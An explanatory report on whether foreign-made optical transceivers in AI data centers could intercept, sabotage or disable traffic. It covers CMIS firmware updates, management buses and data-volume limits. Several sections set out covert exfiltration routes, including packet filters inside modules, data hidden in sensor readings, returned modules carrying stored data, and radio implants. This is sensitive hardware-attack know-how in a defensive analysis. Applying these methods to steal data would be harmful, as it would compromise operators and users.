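# Security risks of foreign-made optical transceivers in AI data centers

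## What is an optical transceiver, and why is it a security question?

An optical transceiver, also called an optical module, is a finger-length plug-in device that converts electrical signals into light for a glass fiber and arriving light back into electrical signals. Data centers need these modules because fast electrical signals weaken and blur in copper. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, a copper cable reaches two meters at most, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). Fiber carries the same signal for hundreds of meters, or between buildings if the operator pays for better modules.

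Chinese companies make more than half of the world's optical transceivers, and many of these go to American cloud companies. US officials have said that an adversary could use them to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the US government was preparing to ban imports of new Chinese models. How reasonable the concern is depends first on what a transceiver contains and what passes through it.

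### The path of one bit

When a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI, sends a result to a GPU in another rack, it first passes the data to a network card in its own server. The card splits the data into packets, addresses each one, and sends them as voltage pulses across a circuit board to a metal cage at the edge of the machine, where the transceiver module sits. Patel and colleagues put the usual distance from the main chip to the cage at 15 to 30 centimeters, which is far enough to spoil the pulses at these speeds.

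Electrical signals from the card first reach the module's digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that works out which values the card sent and corrects their timing. The DSP's output is too weak to control a beam of light, so an amplifier called the driver strengthens it. The laser supplies the light. In some designs a separate modulator varies the brightness of a steady beam, and in others the laser and modulator share one chip. Fast modules commonly use four levels of brightness, so each pulse of light carries two bits. The module sends out several pulses side by side. The fastest switch-to-switch modules in NVIDIA's *800Gbps XDR (200G-PAM4) Transceivers, Copper Cables, and Fiber Parts List* take in eight electrical lanes of 200 gigabits per second and send out two groups of four optical lanes.

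Light crosses 50 meters of fiber in about a quarter of a microsecond. At the far end, a second module sits in a switch, which forwards packets between computers. The module's receiver, a photodetector and an amplifier, turns the light into a voltage. A second DSP determines which of the four levels each pulse had and sends the cleaned-up signal to the switch's chip. That chip reads the address and forwards the packet through another port, where the conversion starts again. In a cluster with three layers of switches, a packet between distant GPUs can pass through twelve modules, two on each of six links.

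The module also contains a microcontroller, which matters for security even though the transmitted data never passes through it. This small, slow computer runs the module's stored software (its firmware), adjusts the laser and configures the DSP. It also exchanges readings and settings with the host (the switch, server or network card that holds the module) over a separate, slow channel called the management interface.

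Most of the expensive chips in a Chinese module come from companies outside China. Li (2026), in *从光模块到光传输，AI竞赛为何离不开中国供应链？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traces the DSPs mainly to Marvell and Broadcom and the high-end lasers to Coherent and Lumentum, all American companies. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) adds Mitsubishi Electric of Japan to the laser suppliers. The Chinese companies' main strength is aligning, packaging and testing these parts in enormous numbers. An American company therefore usually designs the DSP, the only component that handles the traffic as digital values. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company that assembles a module has the last opportunity to change anything in it before it ships.

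### Where the modules sit

Most of the wiring inside a rack of AI servers is still copper. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs with 5,184 copper cables, according to the optics research firm LightCounting (2024). Traffic that leaves the rack travels as light. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a response to investors who thought the copper would replace the optics, points out that each rack has 72 optical ports for the back-end network, one per GPU. The GPUs use this network to exchange intermediate results during training and when answering users.

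A separate front-end network links the servers to storage and to customers. In NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* for the newer GB300 racks, each of the 18 server trays has four network cards for GPU traffic and a fifth for the front end, with two connections of 400 gigabits per second. The distinction matters to an eavesdropper because back-end modules carry far more data, while front-end modules are nearer to the outside world.

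Modules also differ by reach. The cheap ones work up to about 50 meters, according to SemiAnalysis. Those for roughly 500 meters to 2 kilometers can cost two and a half times as much, and "coherent" modules, which go beyond 2 kilometers and can link the buildings of a campus, cost more than ten times as much. Sales of long-reach modules are rising as companies spread one AI system over several sites. Meta has begun the first large deployment of this kind, according to *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026), by the market research firm Cignal AI. Chinese companies have little of the coherent business. Cignal AI lists the main suppliers as Marvell, Acacia, Ciena and Nokia, all with factories outside China. The long links, whose fiber an outsider could reach most easily, therefore depend least on Chinese modules.

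### How many there are

The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) gives a commonly quoted figure of nearly 18,500 transceivers for "a single NVIDIA GB200 cluster". The figure means little without the size of the cluster. Its most likely source is a reference design with 256 racks and 18,432 GPUs in Corning's cabling guide *NVIDIA NVL72 GB200/GB300 Systems*. The design needs 18,432 links from servers to the first layer of switches, the same number again from the first layer to the second, and the same again from the second to the third.

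The only evidence for that source is that the numbers match. If it is the source, then 18,500 is the number of GPUs, or of links at one level, and the number of modules is much higher. Every link has a module at each end. The server ends use 18,432 modules. The links have 92,160 ends on switches, and each switch module in this design serves two links, so those ends use another 46,080 modules, for a total of 64,512.

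Other counts support the higher figure. LightCounting estimated that EOS, a supercomputer NVIDIA built with its previous generation of GPUs, uses about 22,000 modules. It has 608 switches with 64 ports each and about 5,120 server ports, again with two ports to a module. The parts list in NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, for up to eight GB300 racks, also includes the storage, customer and management networks. About a quarter of the modules on it plug into network cards, and most of the rest into switches. The estimates for larger sites come from the cloud company Lambda and from The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* (2025), which covers a scenario NVIDIA presented that year. The table's totals for NVIDIA's racks and Corning's design are sums from their lists.

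| Cluster | GPUs | Modules | Modules per GPU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GB300 racks, all networks | 576 | 3,588 | 6.2 | NVIDIA |
| GB200 reference design, back-end network only | 18,432 | 64,512 | 3.5 | Corning |
| Large GPU data center | 128,000 | about 655,000 | 5.1 | Lambda |
| NVIDIA's 2025 scenario | 400,000 | 2.4 million | 6.0 | The Next Platform |

Five or six transceivers per GPU seems a fair rule of thumb for a large site. The Foundation for American Innovation writes that a typical AI data center has millions of transceivers, but by this rule only sites with several hundred thousand GPUs would have that many. Still, AI data centers use far more transceivers than conventional ones. The Next Platform calculated that a conventional cloud data center would have just under 140,000, compared with 2.4 million in NVIDIA's scenario, because an ordinary server needs one network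 port and a GPU server needs at least one for every GPU.

The numbers could fall later because NVIDIA and Broadcom are starting to build the optics into the switch, next to its main chip, which eliminates the plug-in module and its DSP. But Patel and colleagues did not expect the largest cloud companies to adopt this quickly for links between racks, and Li also expects plug-in modules to remain the most common choice for years.

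### Who makes them

The largest maker is Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company. Cignal AI credits it with $2.6 billion, or 34%, of the $7.7 billion spent worldwide on optical components for data communication in the first quarter of 2026. Cignal AI also estimates that more than 60% of Innolight's business is with the big US cloud companies. Eoptolink, also Chinese, came second with $1.1 billion, about 14%. All Chinese suppliers together had roughly 60% of the total.

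Other published shares are lower or higher, mostly because of differences in measurement. Counterpoint Research gives Innolight about 27%, but that figure covers all of 2025, and Innolight has been growing faster than its market. Cignal AI's own estimate for the first quarter of that year was only 25%. The two firms also disagree about second place, which Counterpoint gives to Coherent with about 17%. Counterpoint counted finished modules, a narrower category than Cignal AI's optical components, which may explain part of the difference.

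Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese makers account for about 60% of revenue but nearly two-thirds of modules shipped, so their average module must sell for less than a competitor's. Innolight and Eoptolink alone hold more than 60% of the market for modules of 800 gigabits per second and above, according to LightCounting data that The Next Web reported. This last figure is probably the most relevant to AI data centers, since new clusters use those speeds.

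### Three harms and a test

Three different fears are mixed together in the public argument.

Interception means taking data, or information about the data, from the traffic that passes through a module. An attacker might want to copy all the traffic, or only to leak small amounts of secret data through a covert channel, a path that was not meant to carry information.

Sabotage means deliberately making equipment fail, slow down or corrupt data. It can work without the attacker contacting the module after delivery, for instance if the module contains a timer or a part designed to wear out early.

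Remote disabling means making equipment stop working by sending a command from outside the site. The damage may be the same as in sabotage, but the attacker chooses when it happens, perhaps during an international crisis, and needs a way to deliver the command.

Officials also mention malware, but it is better thought of as a means to these three harms than as a fourth. If a module could infect its host, the attacker might be able to cause any of them from a far more capable machine. A Chinese refusal to sell modules is a separate problem. It would disrupt buyers because Chinese suppliers hold so much of the market, but it would require no tampering, and installed modules would keep working. Two network equipment vendors who spoke anonymously for Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* guessed that Washington's real aim was to remove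 this kind of chokepoint.

For any of the three harms, an attack through a module needs three things at once:

- a capability in the module, meaning hardware or firmware that can actually do the harm;
- a way to trigger that capability or to reach it from outside;
- a supplier willing to act, or one that a government can force to act.

People in this debate often treat evidence about one of these conditions as settling the whole matter. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Innolight on its list of Chinese military companies, a designation Innolight rejects, according to Electronics360. Even if the designation is justified, it bears on the supplier's willingness and doesn't show that a module can copy traffic.

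Cignal AI, a market analysis firm, is sceptical. It sees "no bona fide security risk", because a transceiver has no outside management connection and cannot store or analyze the data that passes through it. This is a strong argument against wholesale copying, since a module running at 1.6 terabits per second passes 200 gigabytes every second and has nowhere to keep them. It is a much weaker argument against sabotage, because a module can break without storing or transmitting anything. The trigger would not have to arrive over a management connection either. It could be a date, or a pattern hidden in ordinary traffic, all of which runs through the DSP. Market analysis cannot show whether real modules could recognize such a pattern, because that depends on their chips and firmware.

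The third condition applies only to deliberate acts. An implant is a hidden function that someone in the supply chain added on purpose. A flaw is a mistake, such as a firmware bug, that an attacker may find and use. The supplier's loyalty hardly matters for a flaw, because any government or criminal group that can reach the module could exploit it, and a module made in California could have one as easily as a module made in China. Better engineering and prompt updates deal with flaws, but a dishonest supplier could use an update to deliver an implant. Implants and flaws can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a supplier that wanted access could leave a bug on purpose and, if somebody found it, present it as a mistake and fix it.

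## What can a module's firmware control, and who can change it?

A module's firmware controls the laser and the DSP, and it produces every reading the host receives about the module. People with administrator rights on the host can normally change the module's settings, and on many models they can also replace its firmware. The new firmware usually comes from the module's maker, so changing what a module does after delivery tends to take two parties, one who can write firmware the module accepts and one who can load it. An attacker has to be able to do both or deceive one of those parties.

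Standard support for replacing firmware this way is fairly new. Lim and Forsythe (2024), engineers at the component makers Lumentum and TE Connectivity, note in their training talk *CMIS Command Data Block (CDB)* that older management standards such as SFF-8636 had no common procedure for it. Those standards only let the host read and write a module's memory. Fast modules now follow the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS), which first appeared in 2018 and added support for firmware updates in 2019.

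The Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), an industry group of network operators and equipment makers, has published the *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* since 2022. The newest version on OIF's list is revision 5.4, from May 2026. Most of the mechanisms that matter for security were already in revision 5.3 (2024), and OIF's policy is that later revisions in the same series only extend earlier ones.

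### A slow channel beside the fast one

The management interface consists of a few wires. Two of them usually form an I2C bus, a simple connection between chips in which one wire carries data and the other carries a clock signal. The host starts every exchange on this bus, and the module can only reply. The module can use a separate interrupt wire to signal that something needs attention. The host also has a wire for resetting the module and often another for holding it at low power.

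Over the bus, the module appears to the host as a block of memory, with 256 bytes accessible at a time. The first 128 bytes always show the same part of the memory, which holds the most important status information, alarms and controls. The other 128 bytes show one page of a much larger memory, which CMIS divides into numbered pages. The host selects a page by writing its number to the module. Modules with more than eight lanes have several copies of some pages, called banks, with one bank for each group of eight lanes.

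The host can read some of this memory to get the maker's name, part number, serial number, date of manufacture and firmware version, as well as measurements such as temperature, optical power and error rates. It can write to other locations to turn each transmitter on or off, choose the type of link, adjust the electrical signals or reset the module. On a tunable module, it can also set the laser's wavelength. Many modules have test functions that send a known pattern in place of real traffic or return a signal to its sender.

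The microcontroller's firmware collects the module's readings, converts them and writes them to the memory map, so the host sees only what the firmware reports. Firmware could be written to report a false version number, or a normal temperature for an overheating laser. The host can check some of this information independently, for example by counting errors itself or by reading the received light power from the module at the far end, but it has no such check on a version number.

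Makers can also add their own pages and commands. OIF requires a module with such additions to start up like a standard module and to send no extra interrupts until the host enables them. These rules prevent accidental conflicts between different companies' products. The standard doesn't list each maker's additions, so nobody can use it alone to compile a full list of what a module can do.

The password mechanism in CMIS offers little protection. Since revision 5.0, which an earlier industry group published in 2021, the standard has forbidden makers to put standard features behind a password, in keeping with its aim of letting any host manage any maker's module. Makers may still protect their own additions. Some also ask for a password before a firmware update, and SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, has a command for entering it. A company that automates these updates has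 to give the password to its update software, so an intruder who controls that software also gets the password.

The I2C bus is too slow to copy a module's traffic in bulk, but it is fast enough for commands, firmware and small secrets. In fast modules it usually runs at 400 kilobits or 1 megabit per second, while a 1.6-terabit module carries at least 1.6 million times as much data in each direction. I2C takes nine clock cycles to move a byte, so at the higher speed, copying one second of the module's traffic to the host would take about three weeks, even without the extra bytes needed for addresses. A 32-byte encryption key would take less than a millisecond.

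### From insertion to a live link

When a technician plugs an 800-gigabit module into a switch, the module receives power and starts in a state called Reset, with its electronics inactive. When the switch releases the reset wire, the module moves to a state called MgmtInit. Its microcontroller then fills the memory map with default values and starts the management interface, while the transmitters stay off.

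The module then enters ModuleLowPwr and raises an interrupt. The switch can now read the module's identity, firmware version and maximum power draw, and can check that the slot can supply that much power. It also reads a list of "applications", the combinations of electrical and optical signals that the module supports. An 800-gigabit module might offer one link over all eight lanes, or two independent 400-gigabit links over four lanes each.

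This is a good time for an operator to reject an unfamiliar module, because the switch can already read the module's identity and no traffic has passed through it yet. But the identity is normally just text that the firmware supplies. Revision 5.3 introduced an optional cryptographic certificate for modules, which is harder to fake.

If the switch accepts the module, it stops requesting low power. The module enters ModulePwrUp, turns on the rest of its electronics, and then moves to ModuleReady. The switch picks an application and writes its selection to a staging area, along with settings for the electrical signals. Nothing changes until the switch writes to a separate trigger location, which prevents the module from acting on a half-written configuration. The firmware then checks the settings, makes them active and reports success or an error.

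From here on, each link in the module has its own series of states. In DPInit, the firmware prepares the DSP and the other circuits the link needs. In DPInitialized, the link is ready, and it waits there if the switch has disabled any of its transmitters. Otherwise it continues through DPTxTurnOn to DPActivated, and light enters the fiber.

DPActivated shows only that the module has finished its own preparations. The module at the other end must complete the same steps, and the main chips in the two hosts must then recognize each other's signals before packets can flow. While the link is in use, the switch keeps reading temperatures, power levels and error rates, and responds to interrupts.

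The switch does not need to direct all of this in detail. If it leaves the low-power wire inactive, the module powers up without further instructions, and under CMIS it has a default application. The firmware can also take the module out of service on its own by entering the ModuleFault state. OIF intends this state for dangerous conditions, such as corrupted memory or a runaway laser cooler, but leaves the exact conditions to the maker. Only a reset or a loss of power ends it. An operator who sees the fault has to rely on the firmware for the cause, and the firmware may not report one.

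### How a firmware update works

Firmware updates are optional in CMIS, and a module that supports them lists the feature in its memory map. The host starts the update, and CMIS gives the module no way to fetch new firmware itself.

Most modules that support updates store two firmware images, A and B. One runs while the other is on standby. Lim and Forsythe describe the update as three steps: download, run and commit.

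During the download, the host replaces the standby image. It first sends the file's header, which is in the maker's own format and which the host doesn't need to interpret. It then sends the image in blocks of up to about two kilobytes, checking after each that the module has accepted it. When the host reports that the file is complete, the module runs whatever checks its maker has built in. Some designs keep carrying traffic throughout. Loading can take about an hour, according to Lim and Forsythe, and a single command that erases flash memory can take more than a minute.

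Next, the host instructs the module to run the new image. Some modules can switch without disturbing the link, while others drop it temporarily. The old image is still the default at this stage, so if the new one crashes, a reset or power cut brings the old one back.

The last step, the commit, makes the new image the default. Lim and Forsythe advise operators to wait to commit until traffic is flowing and the alarms have cleared. A module must reject a commit for an image it isn't running, so nobody can make an untried image the default.

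These precautions work well against faulty updates but offer little protection from malicious ones, because a malicious update only has to behave normally until the operator commits it. Modules with room for only one image cannot roll back to an earlier version. Some modules also hold a factory image that the CMIS commands cannot replace. OIF says the maker may have other ways to update the firmware, so an operator who blocks the standard commands may not have blocked every way to change it.

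CMIS does not require a module to check who wrote a firmware image before running it. Lim and Forsythe explain that the designers left signatures, encryption and the file format to module makers because, in 2018, host makers wanted to pass a file to the module without processing it. OIF warns host designers not to assume that every module fully validates a new image. One model may accept only firmware signed by its maker, while another may accept any file in the right format.

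A signature check keeps outsiders from loading their own firmware if the maker protects its signing key. It doesn't protect against the maker, or against a government that can force the maker to sign firmware. The two sides of the dispute over Chinese modules worry about different attackers. A buyer worried about criminals should insist on signed firmware, but for a buyer worried about the supplier, the signature only proves that the file came from that supplier.

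CMIS also has an optional procedure for reading the firmware back out of a module. Lim and Forsythe mention that some makers may refuse to support it for security reasons. The procedure depends on a file from the maker and on the module's firmware responding correctly, so it is less useful to an operator who suspects the maker or the firmware.

OIF is now trying to standardize more of this. In September 2025 it announced a project to define a common package for firmware updates, along with information for the host about each package (OIF, 2025). In February 2026 it reported the start of another project, Security for CMIS, which covers authentication, authorization, encryption and integrity checks between host and module (OIF, 2026). Makers can already offer such protections, but without a common standard a host would need different software for each maker's version.

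### Who writes the code

A single update file may contain code from more than one company. OIF says an update can include, for example, the main controller's firmware and code for "internal devices such as converters or DSPs". It recommends that makers put everything into one file with one version number, which is convenient for operators but doesn't show them which part has changed.

Responsibility for a module's firmware usually depends on which chip the firmware runs on. The module maker is responsible for the microcontroller's firmware, which manages the memory map, the laser, the start-up sequence and the update procedure. The DSP's code normally comes from the chip's supplier, often Marvell or Broadcom. The module maker then chooses settings that suit its lasers and other parts, and packages the supplier's code with its own.

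In a typical Chinese module, Chinese firmware controls an American DSP chip running American code. How much safety this provides depends on whether the DSP verifies its code at startup. If the DSP accepts only code signed by its supplier, the module maker can choose a version and adjust the settings but cannot rewrite the program. If it also accepts unsigned code, the module maker could replace the program, and so could an intruder who had taken over the microcontroller. Suppliers tend to share detailed documentation for these chips only under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders have difficulty finding out which DSPs check for signatures. A large cloud company could require its suppliers to disclose this as a condition of purchase.

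Even if the DSP's code were signed, the module maker would still have considerable control through the microcontroller. The microcontroller selects the DSP's operating mode, including any test modes, and can turn off the laser without involving the DSP. An altered DSP program, however, could use only the circuits that the supplier had put on the chip.

Some newer modules, called linear pluggable optics, have no DSP. The host's main chip does the signal processing, and the module only amplifies signals and converts them between electrical and optical form. OIF published an electrical standard for these modules in 2025. The design is mainly meant to save power, but it also removes the one part of the module that handles traffic as digital values, along with that part's firmware. The module still has a microcontroller and a management interface.

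### Who can reach the management interface

The management wires end inside the host. In a switch, they usually lead to the processor that runs the switch's operating system. In a server, they lead to the network card, which passes on requests from the operating system. To use this interface remotely, an attacker has to gain control of the host or of something that can send it commands.

An administrator can easily change a module's firmware. OIF's *CMIS Interoperability Demo* (2025) includes a sample session on a switch, in which one command loads firmware version 2.3.10 into a module and keeps version 2.3.9 on standby. Another command switches to the standby image. Software for test equipment offers more detailed control, and Xena Networks' *CDB*, a guide to one such product, documents commands for the individual steps of an update. On Linux servers, ethtool, a general tool for network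 ports, can read a module's memory. Since 2024, it has also let users with administrator rights update the firmware of some modules.

Large operators usually manage modules through central software instead of logging in to each machine. The software sends requests over a management network to the hosts, which turn them into reads and writes on the bus. In OIF's demonstration, network controllers from Cisco, Infinera and Ciena managed optical modules this way. The modules included two from Chinese makers, one from HG Genuine in a Cisco host and one from Accelink in a Ciena host. Updating the 64,512 modules of the Corning reference design one after another, at an hour each, would take more than seven years, so an operator of that size has to automate the updates and run many in parallel.

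The central software is therefore the most valuable target for anyone who wants to change many modules at once. But an intruder who controlled it could do a great deal of damage through the switches alone. The modules would be useful mainly as a place to hide malicious code, since a module's firmware can survive when the operator erases and reinstalls the host's software.

An ordinary module has no network address. Packets pass through it as a stream of symbols, and none are addressed to it. It doesn't accept logins or connect to its maker's servers, and a person on the internet cannot send it a command as they could to a camera or router. The maker cannot push an update to it either, and has to give the file to the customer, whose staff or software loads it. Cignal AI's observation that transceivers have no outside management connection is correct for these modules, as long as they contain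 only what the designs show.

### Modules with a computer inside

Some specialized modules contain a small computer with an operating system. Huawei's MA5671A, which connects a router to a fiber broadband line, runs Linux, has its own IP address and accepts logins over the network. It needs the computer because it replaces the box that broadband companies install in homes and offices, so it has to register with the company's equipment and process packets.

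Such a module would be too slow for the back-end network of an AI cluster. It receives at most about 2.5 gigabits per second, several hundred times less than the fastest data center modules carry. But its housing is smaller than theirs, so a supplier would have room to add a small computer to a fast module, although that computer could examine only a tiny fraction of the traffic.

Infinera, an American company that Nokia bought in 2025, makes ICE-X modules for long links. Management software can communicate with these modules through the data path, without relying on the host's operating system. Telecom companies like this because they can manage the optics from one place, whatever brand of router holds them. But it also gives an attacker a route to the module that the host may not monitor.

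Ordinary modules may also become easier to reach. PIC Magazine's *OIF advances optical interoperability* (2026) covers a new supplement to CMIS for link training, the process of tuning the electrical signals between host and module. A faster connection becomes more useful as the management interface takes on more work like this. OIF's 2025 presentation named two candidates for future versions: I3C, a faster successor to I2C, and E-SGMII, whose name refers to a gigabit Ethernet connection between chips. An Ethernet connection would be about a thousand times as fast as today's I2C bus, and either the host or the module could start sending. Whether the module also got an address on the operator's network would depend on how the host's designers configured the connection.

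## Could a module steal data or infect the machine it is plugged into?

A module built for spying could probably steal small secrets, such as passwords or selected user prompts, but it could not copy everything that passes through it. Even to steal small secrets, it would need circuits that ordinary modules lack. A malicious module could also, in principle, infect the machine it is plugged into. Engineers have fixed flaws in Linux that such a module could have exploited, but no public report describes a module that did.

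To steal data, a module has to decode the pulses into data, pick out or store the part the attacker wants, and send it to someone outside the site. Modules that do all of this are on sale for slow links. The links in an AI cluster are hundreds of times faster, which makes reading and storing traffic much harder but makes little difference to sending out something as small as a password.

### Seeing the data

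All of the traffic passes through the DSP as bits that have not yet been decoded into packets. On an Ethernet link, the host's main chip first scrambles the data by mixing it with a pseudo-random sequence to prevent long runs of identical values. It then adds bits for error correction and distributes the result in small pieces over several lanes. The main chip at the far end reverses these steps. The DSP can clean up and re-time the signal without reversing any of them.

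Some DSPs find and check the error-correction blocks in live traffic. A module can generally measure errors in that traffic only if its DSP does this, and OIF's management standard includes optional error-rate readings. DSPs in coherent modules do more, because they repackage the traffic for the long link. However, an error-correction block can hold scrambled parts of several packets, so finding a block isn't the same as finding a packet.

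Scrambling would not stop an attacker, because the formula is public. *Reflecthernet* (Granier, Davy and colleagues, 2026) captured the signals of an older, slower kind of Ethernet, reconstructed the scrambler's sequence from known patterns in the traffic, and noted that the scrambler was never meant to provide security. To recover packets, an attacker therefore needs extra circuits in the module, but no secret key.

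*FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much circuitry that is. It describes a 10-gigabit module with a programmable chip between its electrical and optical sides, built to give old switches new functions. The test program replaced the source address of every outgoing packet at full speed. The blocks that turned the electrical and optical signals into packets took up about 7% of the chip's logic, more than the program itself. The module drew about 1.5 watts, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary one.

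An 800-gigabit module carries 80 times as much data as a 10-gigabit one. Tulumello and colleagues warn that even a tenfold increase would require a more powerful chip, which would produce more heat and leave less spare room. But their chip used an old manufacturing process, and faster modules are larger and can draw more power. A determined state could probably have a suitable chip made.

It would have to be a new chip, however, because new firmware can't add circuits to a DSP. A Chinese module maker would have to put another chip in the path of the traffic, replace the DSP with an altered copy, or get help from inside the American company that supplies the DSP. Each would be far harder to do, and easier to discover, than changing the microcontroller's firmware.

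### What would be worth taking

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are probably the most valuable data in an AI data center. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte each. Training data can be much larger. A user's prompt is perhaps two kilobytes, but it may contain a company's source code or a patient's medical history.

How much of a model passes through one back-end module depends on how the operator divides the work among GPUs. In some training setups, each GPU stores a share of the weights and collects the rest from other GPUs when it needs them, so a large part of the model may cross a single link repeatedly. In others, each GPU keeps a fixed part of the model, and the links carry mostly intermediate results. In both cases, the packets typically carry memory addresses rather than the names of files or layers, so an attacker would have to work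 out where each piece belongs.

The front-end network carries less traffic, but much of it is easier for an attacker to use. It carries prompts, answers, training data from storage, and a model's weights when a server loads them. A 400-gigabit connection transfers a terabyte in 20 seconds, with the data in the same order as in the file.

Passwords and access tokens, which let a program use a service without a password, are the most useful small targets because they can open up systems that hold far more data than the module could send. The module is less likely to capture encryption keys, since two computers can agree on a key without sending it over the link. Granier and colleagues note that companies often leave internal network traffic unencrypted because they consider those networks safe. If an operator encrypts its traffic before it reaches the module, the module receives only ciphertext.

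### Storing and choosing

At 800 gigabits per second, a module passes 100 gigabytes every second in each direction. With 8 megabytes of memory, it could hold 80 microseconds of that traffic. The chip that Tulumello and colleagues used has 13.3 megabits of memory, or about 1.7 megabytes, which would fill in 17 microseconds. An attacker would have to record continuously for at least ten seconds to capture the whole terabyte of weights.

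Even with more memory, a module would record data too slowly to keep up with the traffic. A supplier might find room inside for the kind of storage used in fingernail-sized memory cards, which hold a terabyte, but a typical card can record only around 100 megabytes per second, a thousandth of the traffic. The module could collect the weights in pieces over several hours, but training changes them at every step, so the pieces would come from different versions of the model. The weights stop changing once training is finished, but they then cross the network mainly when a server loads them.

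The speed at which a module can send data out also limits how much it can steal. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte takes about 93 days. The table gives times for smaller targets and other speeds. The slowest speed is about what researchers have achieved with a blinking status light, and 100 megabits per second is one eight-thousandth of the traffic on an 800-gigabit link.

| Data | Size | At 1 kilobit/s | At 1 megabit/s | At 100 megabits/s |
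|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 32 bytes | 0.26 seconds | 0.26 milliseconds | 3 microseconds |
| One prompt | 2 kilobytes | 16 seconds | 16 milliseconds | 0.16 milliseconds |
| A million prompts | 2 gigabytes | 185 days | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | about 250 years | 93 days | 22 hours |

A supplier with thousands of modules in one data center could split the data among them. If 1,000 modules each sent a different part at 1 megabit per second, they would send the terabyte in a little over two hours. But the modules would need to be on the right links and coordinate which part each one took, and every additional module would give the operator another chance to notice.

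The hard part of stealing a small secret is recognizing it. The module's filter has to examine every packet at full speed, but later steps can be slow because they handle only the packets the filter picks out. Tulumello and colleagues consider simple checks on a packet's addresses and labels feasible inside a module, but they rule out deep inspection of the contents because it takes too much memory and processing. So a module might be able to copy all packets going to a particular service, but it could hardly search every conversation for a topic.

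A commercial product already works this way on slow links. In *Ghost in the ethernet optic* (2022), the blogger benjojo tested a 1-gigabit module that the Russian company Plumspace sells openly as a networking tool for about $150. It contains a programmable chip and a small Linux computer with 512 megabytes of memory. The chip can copy to the computer any packets addressed to either of two chosen port numbers, which identify services such as web browsing. With more expensive software, the module can also wrap selected packets in new ones and send them to a remote address.

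The Linux computer inside could handle only 125 megabits per second, an eighth of the link's speed. Benjojo's encrypted connection on it managed about 10 megabits per second in one direction and 3.4 in the other. Ten megabits per second is enough to send 600 two-kilobyte prompts every second, but a terabyte would take nine days. The module was noticeably longer than a normal one and its case reached 55 to 60 degrees Celsius, both of which a spy would want to avoid. An 800-gigabit version would need a filter 800 times as fast.

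### Getting the data out

The simplest way for a module to send out stolen data is over the network itself. A module that can build packets can insert them between real ones, and the next switch will forward them if they have a valid address. Packets on the front-end network might reach the internet if the operator's firewalls let them through, but the back-end network often has no route to the outside. The switch at the far end of the link also counts the added packets, which the host never sent, so an operator could detect them by comparing the counts at both ends.

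A second tampered module at the other end of the fiber could remove the hidden data before it reached that module's host. The two modules could then use a signal less visible than packets, such as slight variations in the light that a normal receiver ignores, or an extra wavelength. But fiber in a data center usually runs directly from one module to another, and the hidden signal cannot cross the switch behind the second module because the switch forwards only the packets. If the link is within one building, the stolen data would only reach another rack there.

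This way of getting data out is more useful on fiber that leaves the site, where an outsider could tap the line and act as the receiver. But it adds little to an ordinary fiber tap. If the link is unencrypted, the outsider could already copy all the traffic without help from a module, and if the host encrypts the link, the module has nothing readable to leak.

A module could also send stolen data out through the management bus. It could put the data in a part of its memory that the maker has reserved for its own use, or in the last digits of a temperature reading, for the host to read. The host might well pass the data on. Liu and Chen's *Transceiver and Sensor Monitoring HLD* describes a background program in the switch software SONiC that copies module readings into a database. IP Infusion's *Backend API-support for Custom GET/SET RPC*, a manual for another switch operating system, describes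 a command that lets a remote management program read up to 256 bytes from a chosen page of a module's memory.

If the monitoring software read one disguised byte a minute, a 32-byte token would leave the module in 32 minutes. That is fast enough for an attacker, and nobody would see unusual network traffic. The attacker would still need access to the monitoring data. A dishonest employee might have that access, and so might the supplier, if the operator sends it diagnostic records for malfunctioning modules.

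Stolen data could also leave the data center inside the module. Operators may return failed modules to the maker for repair or a refund, and a module with hidden storage would carry back any data it had collected. The supplier could program the module to fail so that the operator would return it.

Light, sound and heat can carry stolen data out of a machine, but only slowly. Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017), in *xLED*, ran malicious code on network switches and routers to make their status lights blink in patterns that a camera or light sensor could read. Each light sent between 10 and just over 1,000 bits per second. In their comparison of similar methods, fan noise carried a quarter of a bit per second, and heat carried at most eight bits an hour. A pluggable module usually has no status lights of its own, and an attacker would have to control the host to use the host's lights.

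### Radio and the implants that people have built

Radio is faster, and intelligence agencies have used it to get data out of network equipment. In December 2013, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a catalog of surveillance tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It included FIREWALK, an implant that sat inside a standard copper network socket and could record gigabit Ethernet traffic, add its own packets and communicate by short-range radio. In 2008, 50 units cost $537,000. The NSA had therefore fitted a reader, a filter and a transmitter into a part smaller than an optical module, although for a link 800 times slower than today's.

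The same catalog contained simpler implants that don't transmit. They change how strongly they reflect a radio beam the attacker points at them, so they need no power supply. Granier and colleagues built one for an ordinary Ethernet cable from two diodes, two resistors and some copper tape. From three meters away in an office, they recovered nearly all of the traffic in one direction of a 100-megabit link. Earlier implants of this kind had worked only on digital signals of a few million symbols per second, compared with 125 million here.

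Neither device would work in an optical module without changes. Both tapped copper cables, and an 800-gigabit link carries 8,000 times as much data as the one Granier and colleagues read. A module also sits in a metal cage designed partly to keep radio signals in, usually inside a metal rack, and the attacker would need a receiver close by in a guarded building. But many data centers run their management networks over copper cables, which may carry administrators' passwords. Granier and colleagues suggest that a supplier could build their implant into cables at the factory, so an operator worried about foreign hardware should perhaps consider these cables too.

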